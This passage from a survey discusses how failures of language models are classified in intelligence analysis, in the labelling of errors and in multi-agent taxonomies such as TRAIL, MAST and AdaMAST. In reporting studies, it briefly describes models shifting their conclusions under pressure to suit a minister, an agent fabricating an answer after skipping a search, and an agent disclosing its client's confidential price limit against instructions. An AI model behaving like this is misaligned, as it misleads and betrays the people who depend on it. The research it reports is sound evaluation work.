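All three of the main categories that Meng and colleagues call "domain-specific" have counterparts outside cybersecurity. Spurious correlation is a standard term in statistics. Zhang cites general research on contradictory knowledge, which distinguishes conflicts between sources, conflicts between a source and the model's memory, and conflicts within that memory. Meng and colleagues trace some failures on new threats to "distributional shift", the general term for data that differ from a model's training data.

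Many of the subtypes are just as general. A model that relies on an outdated advisory makes the same kind of mistake as one that relies on an overruled case or an old clinical guideline. Applying a warning about Linux servers to every computer in a company is like citing a decision from the wrong jurisdiction.

The three subtypes that probably depend most on cybersecurity's own materials involve reused attack infrastructure, catalogues of attack stages and security scoring systems. They are also the three rarest, each with a frequency below 2%.

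Deliberate deception is a better candidate for a cause of failure that sets cybersecurity apart from medicine and law. Attackers reuse infrastructure and plant false clues to mislead investigators, whereas people who write clinical guidelines don't normally try to deceive their readers. But fraud investigators and intelligence analysts also face deception, so it sets apart fields with an active opponent, not just cybersecurity.

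The clearest differences are in the remedies. When Cheng and colleagues tried two general improvements to retrieval, GPT-4o's score for linking catalogues rose from 0.677 to at most 0.732, while their tailored method reached 0.977. Translating a question into the vocabulary of its source is a general method, but it requires knowledge of the field, such as knowing that APT29, Cozy Bear and Nobelium are the same group. A hospital could use the category "semantic conflict" for drugs with both a brand name and a generic name, but it would need its own list of names to fix the problem.

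## What counts as a failure in intelligence analysis?

Intelligence analysts advise governments on questions that nobody can yet answer for certain, such as whether a rival state is about to test a missile. Suppose satellite photographs show trucks and cranes at a launch site, a defector says a missile test is coming, and a state newspaper announces the launch of a weather rocket. The defector may be lying or have outdated information, and the rival government may have planted the story. The analyst has to judge what is probably true and tell a minister or a general how far to rely on that judgement.

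A lawyer can look up whether a case exists, but an intelligence analyst often has no correct answer to check a judgement against. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, describes how agencies have judged analysis by whether it met professional standards, whether it proved accurate, and whether it made a difference to a decision-maker. Riehle finds all three measures imperfect. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether the analysis was good. If an analyst calls a missile test 70% likely and no test follows, the judgement may still have been sound, because about 30 in 100 such predictions should fail. A warning can also turn out to be inaccurate because it led a government to prevent the event.

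### Turning professional standards into failure categories

US intelligence agencies review their analysts' reports against written standards that grew out of a failure by human analysts. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint judgement by the US agencies, gave a badly flawed account of Iraq's weapons programmes. The National Intelligence University counts it among estimates that expressed confidence without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required reviews of analytic quality, including how analysts express uncertainty. Intelligence Community Directive 203 followed in 2007.

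The 2015 version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies. It has five general standards, and the fifth contains nine "tradecraft" standards for writing reports. The directive describes good analysis, but reversing a standard gives a failure category. The table does this for eight of the tradecraft standards and for the general standard on political independence. (The ninth tradecraft standard concerns charts and other visuals.)

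| Standard | Failure category | Example from the missile case |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the quality of sources | Undisclosed source weakness | The report doesn't mention that the defector left the country five years ago |
| Express and explain uncertainty | Misstated uncertainty | It says a test "will" happen when the evidence supports only "likely" |
| Separate evidence from assumptions and judgements | Judgement presented as fact | It says the photographs show "launch preparations" when they show trucks and cranes |
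| Weigh alternatives | Missing alternative | It never considers a weather rocket |
| Address implications for the reader | Missing implication | It doesn't mention that the missile could reach an ally |
| Argue clearly and logically | Ignored contrary evidence | It leaves out an intercepted message about a delay |
| Explain changes of judgement | Unexplained change | It says "likely" a week after an earlier report said "unlikely", without giving a reason |
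| Make accurate judgements | Wrong or evasive judgement | It says only that a test "is possible" |
| Stay independent of political considerations | Slanted judgement | It plays down the threat because the minister wants a treaty |

These categories come from mistakes that people make, not from observed model errors, so they may miss problems that are common in models but rare in analysts. For example, an invented source would break several of the standards, but no standard specifically covers fabrication, presumably because ODNI did not expect analysts to make up their sources.

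Several of the categories also appear in other fields. A missing alternative is an omission, and it can result from premature closure, the same bias that leads doctors to settle on a diagnosis too early. However, none of ErrorAtlas's 17 general categories covers misstated uncertainty, which can occur in a report even if every fact in it is correct.

ODNI's rules on uncertainty are unusually exact. "Likely" must mean a probability of 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95% and "almost certain" 95–99%. Analysts must also distinguish likelihood from confidence, which describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement. For example, an analyst with excellent sources could have high confidence that the chance of a test is roughly even. To prevent confusion, ODNI forbids analysts to state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A model that writes "we have high confidence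 that a test is likely" breaks this rule, but a grader built for general chat would probably not flag it.

Weighing alternatives also takes more than listing them. Evidence helps an analyst choose between two hypotheses only if it is more probable under one than under the other. Bayes' rule shows why:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

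Suppose a missile test and a weather rocket launch start out equally probable. Trucks at the site are 90% likely in both cases, so seeing them leaves the odds even. A warning for ships to avoid a distant area of sea might be 80% likely before a missile test and 10% likely before a weather launch, so seeing one moves the odds to 8 to 1 in favor of a missile test, or a probability of about 89%. A model that cites the trucks as support for a missile test has made an error, even though the trucks are there.

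### Applying the standards to a model

AI systems were being held to these standards before ChatGPT. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021) used the directive as a framework for evaluating them. Under the second standard, a system should indicate the uncertainty in both its data and its decisions.

In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024) worked out what two of the standards would require of a generative AI tool. McMahon, a US intelligence analyst, wrote the paper during a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center. To separate evidence from judgement, a tool would have to cite documents that the analyst can open, mark direct quotations, and report observations before interpreting them. In McMahon's example, a surveillance team watches a suspected spy drive through stop lights and go the wrong way down a one-way street. The tool should list these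 facts rather than report only that the suspect drove "evasively". It could add that the driving suggests an attempt to escape surveillance if it cites a source describing such attempts. If a later report showed that someone else had been driving, the tool would have to revise its assessment.

To meet the standard on alternatives, the tool would have to offer plausible rival explanations, state what each one assumes, and explain why each is weaker than the main judgement. McMahon proposed these criteria for a future experiment and published no model results.

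A program can check some of the criteria, such as whether quoted words appear in the source. Others, such as plausibility, need an expert, and experts do not apply the standards consistently. *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) studied how reliably raters could use the standards to assess intelligence reports. *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, an editorial that summarises the study, reports that single raters had poor reliability and that a sound assessment needed a group of three or more. A trial to validate an LLM judge would therefore be expensive, because several experts would need to read every report.

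In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a US Air Force intelligence unit poses how to measure whether language models meet these standards as an open research question. Researchers have tested some of the skills the standards require, but apparently nobody has published a test of a current model against the full set.

### Tests of single skills

*GeopoliticalQA* (2026) is the benchmark closest in subject to intelligence analysis. It has 5,525 questions and answers based on 415 geopolitical and intelligence reports, and tests whether a model can find and use what a report contains. That is useful for an analyst with hundreds of reports to search, but a model could answer every question correctly by repeating judgements that later proved wrong.

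*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) had 19 models assign a number to each of 11 probability expressions and compared their answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models differed from people mainly on the words between fixed points such as "impossible" and "even chance", which are the words analysts most need. Asking for an explanation made each model's answers more consistent but increased the differences between models. When tested on converting in both directions, from words to numbers and back, a few models did no better than chance.

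These results don't show whether a model can follow ODNI's definitions, because ordinary usage differs from them too. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) compiles earlier studies of human usage. In one, the middle half of the answers for "likely" ran from 55% to 85%, so at least a quarter of the respondents put the word above ODNI's ceiling of 80%. A developer could probably fix the wording by having the model produce a number and a program choose the word, but this would not check whether the number was sound.

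**Weighing sources.** In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a model reads a group conversation in which sources give conflicting estimates, and then gives its own. The researchers varied how one source presented its estimate and how many of the other three agreed with it. They measured that source's influence as

$$\text{SPI} = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's estimate, $a$ is the chosen source's estimate and $c$ is the average of the others. Suppose three sources say a base has 100 soldiers and the fourth says 200. A model that weighs all four equally would answer 125, for an SPI of 0.25. If a more authoritative tone from the fourth source moved the answer to 175, the SPI would be 0.75, although the evidence had not changed.

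A high SPI isn't always a mistake, since one eyewitness can deserve more weight than three people repeating a rumour. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) addresses this with fictional scenarios that vary how reliable the sources are and how independent they are of one another. It warns that a model's sensitivity to these cues does not make its conclusions correct.

*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tests whether models prefer newspapers, government sources or social media when equally plausible facts conflict. But no fixed preference would suit an intelligence analyst, because a state newspaper may be poor evidence of what is on a launch pad but good evidence of what the government wants people to believe.

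General tools can leave out source quality. *ConflictScore* (2026), a measure of how models handle conflicting documents, treats every document as equally reliable. Having a model assess the documents' trustworthiness first raised the score on a test of truthful answers only from 85.03 to 85.19. That test was not designed around deliberate deception, so the small gain is weak evidence of how much source assessment would help an analyst.

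*Before the Action* (2026) is a benchmark for generating hypotheses that draws on techniques analysts already use. One is analysis of competing hypotheses, in which the analyst marks each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation. Part of the evaluation compares two sets of hypotheses side by side. This can show which set is better, but both could still lack the true explanation.

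More hypotheses can also mean more false ones. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models and people on two correlation-judgment tasks and one conspiracy-belief task. Most of the models showed a stronger tendency than the people to see patterns that did not exist. This is one of the few results here based on observed model errors, and the errors resemble the spurious correlations in cyber threat intelligence.

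*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested whether 14 frontier models kept their conclusions when researchers pushed them in one direction. The models most likely to be right under neutral conditions were often the most likely to change their conclusions under pressure. An agency that chose a model by its accuracy on ordinary benchmarks could therefore end up with one more likely to change its conclusions to suit a minister.

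*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review, finds the most realistic evidence in CyberThreat-Eval, an evaluation on the border between intelligence analysis and cybersecurity. Models had to judge the relevance of 488 articles, research 55 web addresses in depth and draft reports with stated levels of confidence. None met the quality that working analysts need. The review contrasts this result with a study in which GPT-4o beat human experts on structured knowledge, and concludes that the design of an evaluation can determine its result.

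### BENGAL and its taxonomies

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, has a programme that could supply categories based on models' own failures. The programme, BENGAL (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations), requires each team to write a taxonomy of "threat modes" within its chosen topic and build software to detect or reduce them.

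In December 2023, IARPA's *BENGAL* (2023) listed four topics: biases and diverse perspectives, hallucinations and inferences, the safe flow of sensitive information, and unreliable or "poisoned" sources. The current programme page, IARPA's *BENGAL*, lists only the last three. The first topic included ways to use models to expose analysts' blind spots, which made it the closest match to the standard on alternatives. The page gives no reason for dropping it, and "Bias Effects" remains in the programme's name. The start date has also moved from 2024 to 2026. Hansen (2024) reported in the trade publication MeriTalk that IARPA had already chosen its teams, while all four topics were still in place.

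The topic on sensitive information covers a hazard rather than an error. A user might ask a series of harmless questions whose answers are all accurate but together reveal a secret.

The meaning of "hallucination" can change between fields. In law, a claim that no source supports is usually a failure. IARPA's *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)* (2023) warns that restricting a model to confirmed text also blocks correct and plausible inferences. An analyst may have to infer whether a missile test will happen next week when no document says that it will. A detector that flags every sentence without a supporting source would therefore flag much of the analysis. In intelligence analysis, an inference is a failure if the evidence does not justify it or if it is presented as established fact.

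The resulting taxonomies may be hard to compare. McKinnon (2023), in *BENGAL Program Overview*, told applicants that there would be no shared tasks and that each team would propose its own measures and targets. The methods must work across different language models. The teams cannot use classified information, so even a successful detector would be untested on much of the material that analysts handle. The five lead organisations are Carnegie Mellon, Columbia, IBM, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California, and Los Alamos National Laboratory checks their results.

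The teams have published little so far that bears on failure categories. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) credits BENGAL funding but is about detecting AI-written text. Adams (2026), in *CEDAR project aims to reduce LLM hallucinations*, describes early work by Columbia and the University of Illinois but gives no figures. The researchers separate hallucinations that contradict facts about the world from those that contradict the conversation so far. They also sort answers by how they change with the model's "temperature", a setting that controls randomness. These categories include stable knowledge, lucky guesses, and stable and fragile misinformation.

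Illinois researcher Dilek Hakkani-Tur says no current method can detect a model that is confidently wrong at every temperature. Hakkani-Tur calls this "fragile misinformation", but an error that persists at every temperature sounds more like the stable kind, so the definitions may still need work.

The project also aims to train models to say "I don't know" when they lack knowledge. That would often be an improvement in medicine or law, but ODNI tells analysts not to "avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". If the evidence supports a rough estimate, an analyst should give it and explain its weaknesses.

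### When the analyst and the model fail together

Some failures do not appear in the model's output. Suppose three analysts separately ask the same model what could explain activity at a launch site. It suggests a missile test or a weather rocket to each of them, both reasonable, and none of them considers a bluff. Their manager treats their agreement as independent confirmation. The model's answer is only slightly incomplete, but it narrows the thinking of people whose job is to challenge one another.

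A model can have this effect early, by framing the question before the analyst has formed a view. Its fluent prose can also make a weak argument seem well understood. Junior analysts who take their questions to a model may get less practice defending their judgements to colleagues. These concerns are plausible but largely unmeasured in intelligence work. McMahon cites studies of other knowledge workers in which some people did better with AI tools, while others relied too heavily on the tools instead of using their own judgement.

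McMahon proposes amending the directive to require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their own judgement and be able to explain their reasoning. Compliance would be hard to check from a finished report, because an analyst can sincerely give reasons that first came from the model.

A better check would be to record the analyst's estimate before and after seeing the model's. Psychologists who study advice already measure this shift, and the SPI adapts their method. If an analyst starts at 40%, the model suggests 80% and the analyst settles on 70%, the analyst has moved three-quarters of the way to the model's estimate. Such a large move is reasonable if the model is usually right. It becomes a failure of the pair if analysts move just as far when the model is wrong, and researchers can find that out only by using cases where they know the answer.

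## How reliably can an error be assigned to a category?

Raters can differ widely on how many failures belong to a category, even when they examine the same failures. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty, of PayPal, had people and an LLM judge look for one type of failure in the same 142 wrong answers. The people found it in 36.6% of them and the judge in 66.2%. So if a hospital and a law firm using the same model reported rates this far apart, the difference could come from the raters, even if the model fails no differently in law.

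A difference between domains could therefore come from the labelling rather than the model, and published agreement figures aren't enough to tell which. Le's law students agreed with one another more closely than Ren and colleagues' chat annotators did, but the two groups applied different definitions to different material, so the gap doesn't show that legal errors are easier to label.

### A failure that seemed to dominate

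Beesetty set out to study how models go wrong on grade-school maths problems in eleven languages. Twelve models produced 2,316 usable answers, of which 1,546 were wrong. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as the judge, read each answer and looked for evidence of three failures:

- Compositional collapse: the model notices a required part of the problem, such as a rate that changes partway through, and later drops or misuses it.
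- Reasoning drift: the early steps are correct, but a later step introduces an error that spreads through the rest of the solution.
- Format instability: the answer breaks a required structure. (This applied to only one group of problems.)

Anything else went into a leftover category. Collapse came out as the most common failure in all twelve models.

The judge could find more than one failure in an answer, and did so in 50.1% of the wrong answers. Nearly all of these showed both collapse and drift. The definitions make this overlap likely. If a model handles a changing rate correctly at first but leaves it out in step four, it has both dropped part of the problem and made a late error. To give each answer a single label, a program checked for collapse first and stopped at the first match, so it counted every answer with both failures as collapse.

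The results for Claude Haiku 4.5, the most accurate of the twelve models, show what this does. It got 59 answers wrong. The published percentages imply the following breakdown, assuming that all of its overlaps were between collapse and drift:

| Evidence in the answer | Wrong answers | Label if collapse is checked first | Label if drift is checked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse only | 21 | Collapse | Collapse |
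| Drift only | 14 | Drift | Drift |
| Both | 18 | Collapse | Drift |
| Neither | 6 | Other | Other |

Checking for collapse first gives 39 cases of collapse and 14 of drift. Checking for drift first gives 32 cases of drift and 21 of collapse. The order determines which failure looks much more common, even though the answers and the judge's evidence are the same. Counting every failure found in each answer avoids this problem and gives 39 answers with collapse and 32 with drift. These counts add up to more than 59 because 18 answers show both failures.

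Swapping these two checks changed which failure was most common in eleven of the study's twelve models. The three checks can run in six orders, and collapse's share of failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4% depending on the order. Collapse was the most common failure under three orders, and drift was the most common under the other three.

Overlap also varied between models, from 10.9% of failures for Claude Sonnet 5 to 72.3% for Neural-Chat-7b, a much weaker model. Claude Sonnet 5 was judging its own answers, which may have affected its figure. The order of the checks therefore distorts some models' results far more than others'. The same could happen with two domains if errors overlap more in one of them.

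The order in which rules are applied also affects labels outside maths problems. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) covers agents working in Polish, where reversing the order would relabel 101 of one model's 140 failures. In *NovelAPIBench* (2026), a test of how models learn unfamiliar programming functions, the judge is still instructed to apply the rules in order and pick the first that matches. This order has some logic, because a model has to choose the right function before it can get the inputs wrong, but it also affects how common each failure appears to be.

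### Agreement on the answer but not the category

Beesetty then tested whether other raters would identify the same cases of collapse. One native speaker of each of the eleven languages reviewed a share of 179 answers. These raters agreed almost perfectly with the judge on whether an answer was right (kappa 0.932), but only slightly more than expected by chance on whether a wrong answer showed collapse (kappa 0.093).

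Of the 142 answers that the reviewers considered wrong, the judge and the reviewer both saw collapse in 38 and neither saw it in 34. The judge alone saw it in 56, and the reviewer alone in 14. They agreed on 50.7% of the answers, compared with 45.7% expected by chance. The low kappa here reflects real disagreement, on about half of the answers, unlike the low kappa for Zec and colleagues' clinical trials.

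The category may have been too vague for anyone to apply consistently, or the judge may have applied it differently from people. To find out, Beesetty had a different native speaker of each language label the same 142 answers without seeing the earlier labels. These reviewers marked 21 answers "unclear". On the other 121, the two sets of human labels agreed with a kappa of 0.659, while neither set's kappa with the judge exceeded 0.094. Counting all the unclear answers as collapse lowers the kappa between the human sets to 0.467, which is still far higher than the judge's kappa with either set.

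Beesetty next gave the same judge model the instructions that the human reviewers had received. On the 106 answers where everyone gave a definite label, its kappa with the second set of reviewers rose from 0.147 to 0.636, nearly as high as the agreement between people. Its agreement with its own earlier labels was only 0.197. The problem was therefore mostly in the original instructions rather than in the model or the idea of sorting failures into categories.

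The two sets of instructions differed in several ways. The original prompt counted parts of the problem that the model had invented, as well as parts it had noticed. It also told the judge to grade against the reference answer and to search every answer for every type of failure, which may encourage a judge to find something. The reviewers got an example and a single yes-or-no question. Beesetty can't tell which difference mattered most. The example may have led the reviewers and the judge to the same narrow reading of the category, so they might not agree if given a different example.

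Judges given identical instructions can still disagree. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three judge models used the same prompts to label treatment advice, and their average kappa was 0.118. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) reports much higher agreement, with kappas of at least 0.57 between human experts and two models on seven error categories. Its guidelines included rules for ambiguous cases, which may have helped, but the models and tasks also differed.

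Simple programs can label errors unreliably too. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026) used keywords to sort written feedback on faulty school test questions. When GPT-5.1 relabelled 450 questions from the same feedback, its agreement with the keyword program on the main category was low, with a kappa of 0.27. The program assigned a category whenever certain words appeared, so a passing mention of spelling could determine the category even if the feedback was criticising something else. The program did much better on factual errors, with an F1 score of 0.84.

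Raters often agree less on the kind of error than on whether there is one. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), human raters had a kappa of 0.80 on whether answers to riddles were correct but agreed less on error types. The researchers therefore used the error types only for description.

### When the test question is wrong

Some of the gap between Beesetty's judge and the reviewers came from a translation mistake. One problem is to work out what percentage of a group of puppies have spots. In English, each of Ibrahim's dogs has 13 puppies "with spots", but the Bengali and Chinese versions leave out that phrase. The correct answer to the translated question is therefore 11%, but the answer key lists 89%.

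The judge compared the models' answers with the key and usually concluded that the models had dropped part of the problem. It found collapse in 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese answers to the affected questions. One set of reviewers found it in only four of those answers, and the other in eight. One reviewer, who didn't know about the mistake, noted that the model had treated Ibrahim's puppies as unspotted because the question never mentioned spots.

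Over the full sample, the judge found collapse 1.81 times as often as the reviewers did. Without the group of problems that contained the faulty translations, the ratio fell to 1.17. But kappa rose only to 0.180, and the judge and the reviewers still disagreed on about four in ten answers. As with Meng and colleagues' cybersecurity labels, similar totals don't show that raters agree on individual cases.

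The exact figures may not hold in other fields, because the problems had only eight underlying structures and Beesetty both defined the category and was one of the reviewers. In medicine or law, quite possibly fewer than half of the failures would fit several categories. No overlap at all seems less likely, since many of the medical and legal errors in earlier examples fit more than one label.

### Expert labels on agent traces

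Agents' errors are especially hard to label because agents take many steps and often use several tools. A *trace* is the full record of a run, including every step, tool call and output. For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) collected 117 traces from agents answering research questions in the GAIA benchmark and 31 from agents fixing software bugs in SWE-bench. Four annotators with software expertise labelled 841 errors, using about 20 categories in three broad areas: reasoning, planning and coordination, and system execution.

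Deshpande and colleagues describe agreement as high because reviewers who checked some of the traces changed only 5–6% of the steps. But reviewers who start from existing labels may accept labels they wouldn't have chosen. Most steps also contain no error, which makes them easy to leave alone. So the figure doesn't measure how often two experts working independently would choose the same category.

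In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) found several problems with how annotators had labelled agents' errors. In one trace, an agent skipped a planned search and made up the answer. The annotators labelled this both "goal deviation", which is a planning error, and "instruction non-compliance", which is a reasoning error. In another, an agent sent the same kind of faulty command to a tool several times, and the annotators sometimes blamed the tool's step and sometimes the model's. They labelled a third agent's search as wasteful repetition, although the agent had sensibly replaced an overly specific search with a broader one. Madvil and colleagues had an interest in finding such problems, since the labels determine how well their own evaluation tool scores, but they published the relevant parts of the traces, so readers can check these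 examples.

*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru et al., 2026) tested how closely models could match the experts' labels on the 117 GAIA traces. Four models labelled each trace, cited evidence for each label, and could revise their labels once after seeing the others'. A label counted if at least two models chose it. Agreement with the experts (kappa) was about 0.34 for the fine categories and 0.725 for the three broad areas.

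Cemri and colleagues also compared TRAIL's own categories with 29 that an automated process had derived from agent traces. With the same models and prompts, the derived list matched the experts' labels better on the broad areas (0.682 against 0.516), even though the experts had used TRAIL's list. This may be because specific descriptions are easier for models to match to evidence. But this comparison counted a label if even one model chose it. When two models had to agree, the derived list's score dropped to 0.500. Cemri and colleagues don't report TRAIL's score under that rule, so its disadvantage may depend on how labels were counted.

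The derived categories are mostly subdivisions of TRAIL's. A model found a clear match for 28 of the 29, and six of them fell under "incorrect problem identification". Judging by their names, these six include confusing two entities, using the wrong date and filtering a table incorrectly. Some of the matches look loose, such as the placement of an error in configuring tracking tags in the same group.

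The models agreed with one another much more than with the experts. On the fine categories, kappas between pairs of models ranged from 0.59 to 0.79, but each model's kappa with the experts was between 0.30 and 0.33. Showing the models one another's labels probably increased their agreement. A research team that used only LLM judges could easily mistake that agreement for evidence that the labels were right.

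Other researchers use TRAIL to test tools that find errors automatically. The table gives F1 scores for identifying the categories of error in a trace, with common categories counting for more:

| System | GAIA traces | SWE-bench traces |
|---|---|---|
| Best single models in the original 2025 tests | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Madvil and colleagues, using GPT-5.4 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Sanayei and colleagues, using GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.53 | 0.68 |

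Madvil and colleagues' system evaluates the whole run and each step separately. The system in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) checks every claim about a trace against the trace before accepting it. The two designs are quite different but score almost the same, perhaps because inconsistent expert labels limit how well any system can score. A second, independent set of expert labels would help test this.

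The two systems' scores for finding both the category and the location of an error on the SWE-bench traces, 0.64 and 0.10, aren't comparable. Madvil and colleagues report the share of their system's flagged errors that match an expert's label, while Sanayei and colleagues report the share of the experts' labels that their system found.

### Broad labels and fine labels

Merging categories raises agreement partly because disagreements within a merged category no longer count. If an expert labels an error as misreading a tool's output and a model labels it as misunderstanding the question, they disagree about the category, but TRAIL classes both as reasoning errors. Merging doesn't help with "goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance", which describe the same behaviour but belong to different areas.

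Fine categories also tend to be rare, so raters see few examples of each. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), agreement was much higher for common translation errors than for rare ones, and no model matched the human labels for errors in currency formats. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that models could sometimes recognise broad types of failure in debates between agents, but had difficulty when a label required them to trace a mistake to a particular turn or decide whether a later reply had fixed it.

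Broad labels, however, are less useful for deciding what to repair. "Reasoning error" covers both an agent that uses the wrong year and one that confuses two people with the same name, but a date check would fix only the wrong year. "Factual error" also covers both an invented court case and an overruled one. Someone comparing medicine with law may therefore have to choose between a broad result that is fairly reliable but hard to act on and a detailed one that may reflect differences between the raters.

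Broad labels aren't always reliable. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people used 17 top-level codes to label errors in agent runs, and their kappa was only 0.472. They agreed on 86.8% of their decisions, but that figure probably includes many easy decisions that a code did not apply.

But some very specific questions get consistent answers. Sanayei and colleagues tested their system on 2,586 criteria for personal-assistant tasks, such as whether the total in a saved report matched the account data. It disagreed with the human labels on only 65, and all but three of these disagreements were about how to read the criterion rather than what the evidence showed. In *CodeTracer* (2026), annotators agreed on which step had caused a coding agent to fail with a kappa of 0.73. Raters can answer questions like these by pointing to something in the record, whereas deciding whether a model "noticed" a detail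 and then dropped it takes more interpretation. Evaluators may avoid some of the trade-off by asking specific yes-or-no questions and grouping the answers into broad areas afterwards.

### Four checks before comparing rates

Beesetty recommends four checks before anyone compares failure rates across models. They would be just as useful for comparing domains:

1. Change the order in which the program checks for categories. If the most common failure changes, report how many failures show any evidence of each category instead.
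2. Report how many failures fit more than one category.
3. Have people label a sample that includes the hard cases. Beesetty's early results, from six languages, showed collapse at nearly the same rate for the judge (62.1%) and the reviewers (58.6%). The gap appeared only with the remaining languages, where the models did worse.
4. If a judge consistently finds a failure more often than people do, read the cases responsible before treating the difference as a general rate.

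Changing the order and counting overlaps take little work because the evidence already exists. Human labels take more, and one reviewer per case may not be enough. With only one, Beesetty would have blamed the category instead of the judge's instructions. A comparison between medicine and law would need at least two qualified reviewers in each field, since a prompt that makes a judge agree with doctors may not make it agree with lawyers.

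## How much do taxonomies overlap when each is built from its own domain's errors?

Different teams built the medical, legal and cybersecurity taxonomies using different methods, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the domain from the effect of the team. A fairer test would run one procedure on errors from several domains and count how many categories recur. The closest thing to this comes from research on AI agents, where a system called AdaMAST wrote a separate list of failures for each of six kinds of task. The average Jaccard overlap between two lists was only 0.14, or 0.47 for the broadest failures alone.

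### MAST, a fixed list

AdaMAST grew out of MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, built MAST for systems in which several agents work together, for example with one writing code and another checking it. With six expert annotators, they studied seven popular frameworks on more than 200 tasks. Their list has 14 failure modes in three groups:

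- System design, such as disobeying the task, repeating a step or losing the conversation history
- Misalignment between agents, such as failing to ask for clarification or ignoring another agent's input
- Task verification, such as stopping too early or checking a result incorrectly

None of these names refers to a particular field, so researchers can try the list wherever agents work in teams. In a later post with IBM researchers, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) used it to classify the failures of agents that handle faults in computer systems.

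MAST's failure modes don't always fit well. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies them to three failures by teams of forecasting agents. Two fit clearly. In the third, agents trying to reach a consensus anchored on a midpoint, which doesn't match any single mode well. The paper chooses mode 2.4 as the closest and describes it as agents settling on different interpretations of the same target. But *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) lists mode 2.4 as "information withholding". Using the same list doesn't make results comparable if its users define the modes differently.

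Shekkizhar and colleagues studied agents that work for different people or companies and keep their files private, as when a buyer's agent negotiates with a seller's. From more than 2,500 runs in legal, sales, security, commerce and other scenarios, they derived 20 failure modes and mapped them to MAST. Five are the same as a MAST mode, six are more acute forms of one, two change the meaning of one, and seven have no MAST counterpart.

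Information withholding is one of the failure modes whose meaning changes between settings. In MAST it is a failure because teammates need the information, but when agents represent opposing sides, an agent can fail by revealing it. In one run, an agent negotiating a lease told the other side its client's private price limit of $350,000, despite instructions not to disclose it.

Other failure modes apply across domains unchanged. In an antitrust task, an agent reported that an expert's report was "not provided", although another agent had it and the first had never asked. In a sales task, an agent blamed a missing record on a marketing agent it had never contacted. Shekkizhar and colleagues class both as "confident false missing". This is only weak evidence that domains share a core set of failures, because they built one list from all the scenarios. They also left out general model errors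 and kept only failures that arise from the separation between agents, so their list would not include a misread statute.

### How AdaMAST builds a list

Members of the MAST group introduced AdaMAST in July 2026. They argue that each agent system needs a list derived from its own traces, because its failures depend on its agents' roles, its tools and its tasks. (AdaMAST also produced the 29 categories that matched the experts' labels on the TRAIL traces.) Each category, or *code*, has a name, a definition and a description of the evidence that would show it. A language model writes all the codes, but the developers fixed three axes for them in advance:

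- System-level codes cover failures that could affect almost any agent, such as looping or breaking the required format.
- Role-specific codes cover failures of one member of the team, such as an agent that is supposed to improve an answer and makes it worse.
- Domain-specific codes cover failures in the subject itself, such as an answer that violates a physical law.

The model builds the list in four main stages:

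1. It reads a sample of traces and describes the domain, its terminology and its common errors.
2. It works out what role each agent plays and how the agents are connected. A simple program also flags patterns such as looping, refusals and tool errors.
3. It drafts codes for each axis separately, with two passes per axis, and merges similar ones.
4. It removes duplicates across the axes, checks that each code is on the right axis and looks for gaps.

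The draft list then has to pass an agreement check. Four models label traces that weren't used to write the list. They look for errors independently, then compare findings and discuss their labels. The list passes if the average kappa between pairs of models is at least 0.75 and coverage is at least 0.70. If it fails, AdaMAST merges, adds or renames codes and tries again, for up to five rounds of five traces each.

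The gate's kappa applies to broad areas of failure, so the models can pass a list while disagreeing about individual codes. Discussion also tends to raise agreement, which makes the gate easier to pass. On the TRAIL traces, models agreed with one another on fine categories far more than they agreed with experts, so passing the gate doesn't show that experts would use the codes in the same way.

In 203 recorded runs, the median list shrank from 24 draft codes to 20 final ones. The final lists had between 6 and 54 codes.

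A list can also go out of date. In one experiment, a search program repeatedly redesigned a team of agents that solved olympiad problems. AdaMAST's list for this team had 36 codes near the start and 16 at the end. Some failures stopped occurring, while the new designs introduced others. The type of problem stayed the same, so two lists can differ for reasons other than the domain.

### Overlap across six settings

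The developers compared the lists for six task settings. The table shows the number of codes on each axis, with one domain-specific example from each list:

| Setting | Task | System | Role | Domain | Example of a domain-specific failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-CS | Competitive programming | 5 | 13 | 7 | Chooses a method too slow for the problem's limits |
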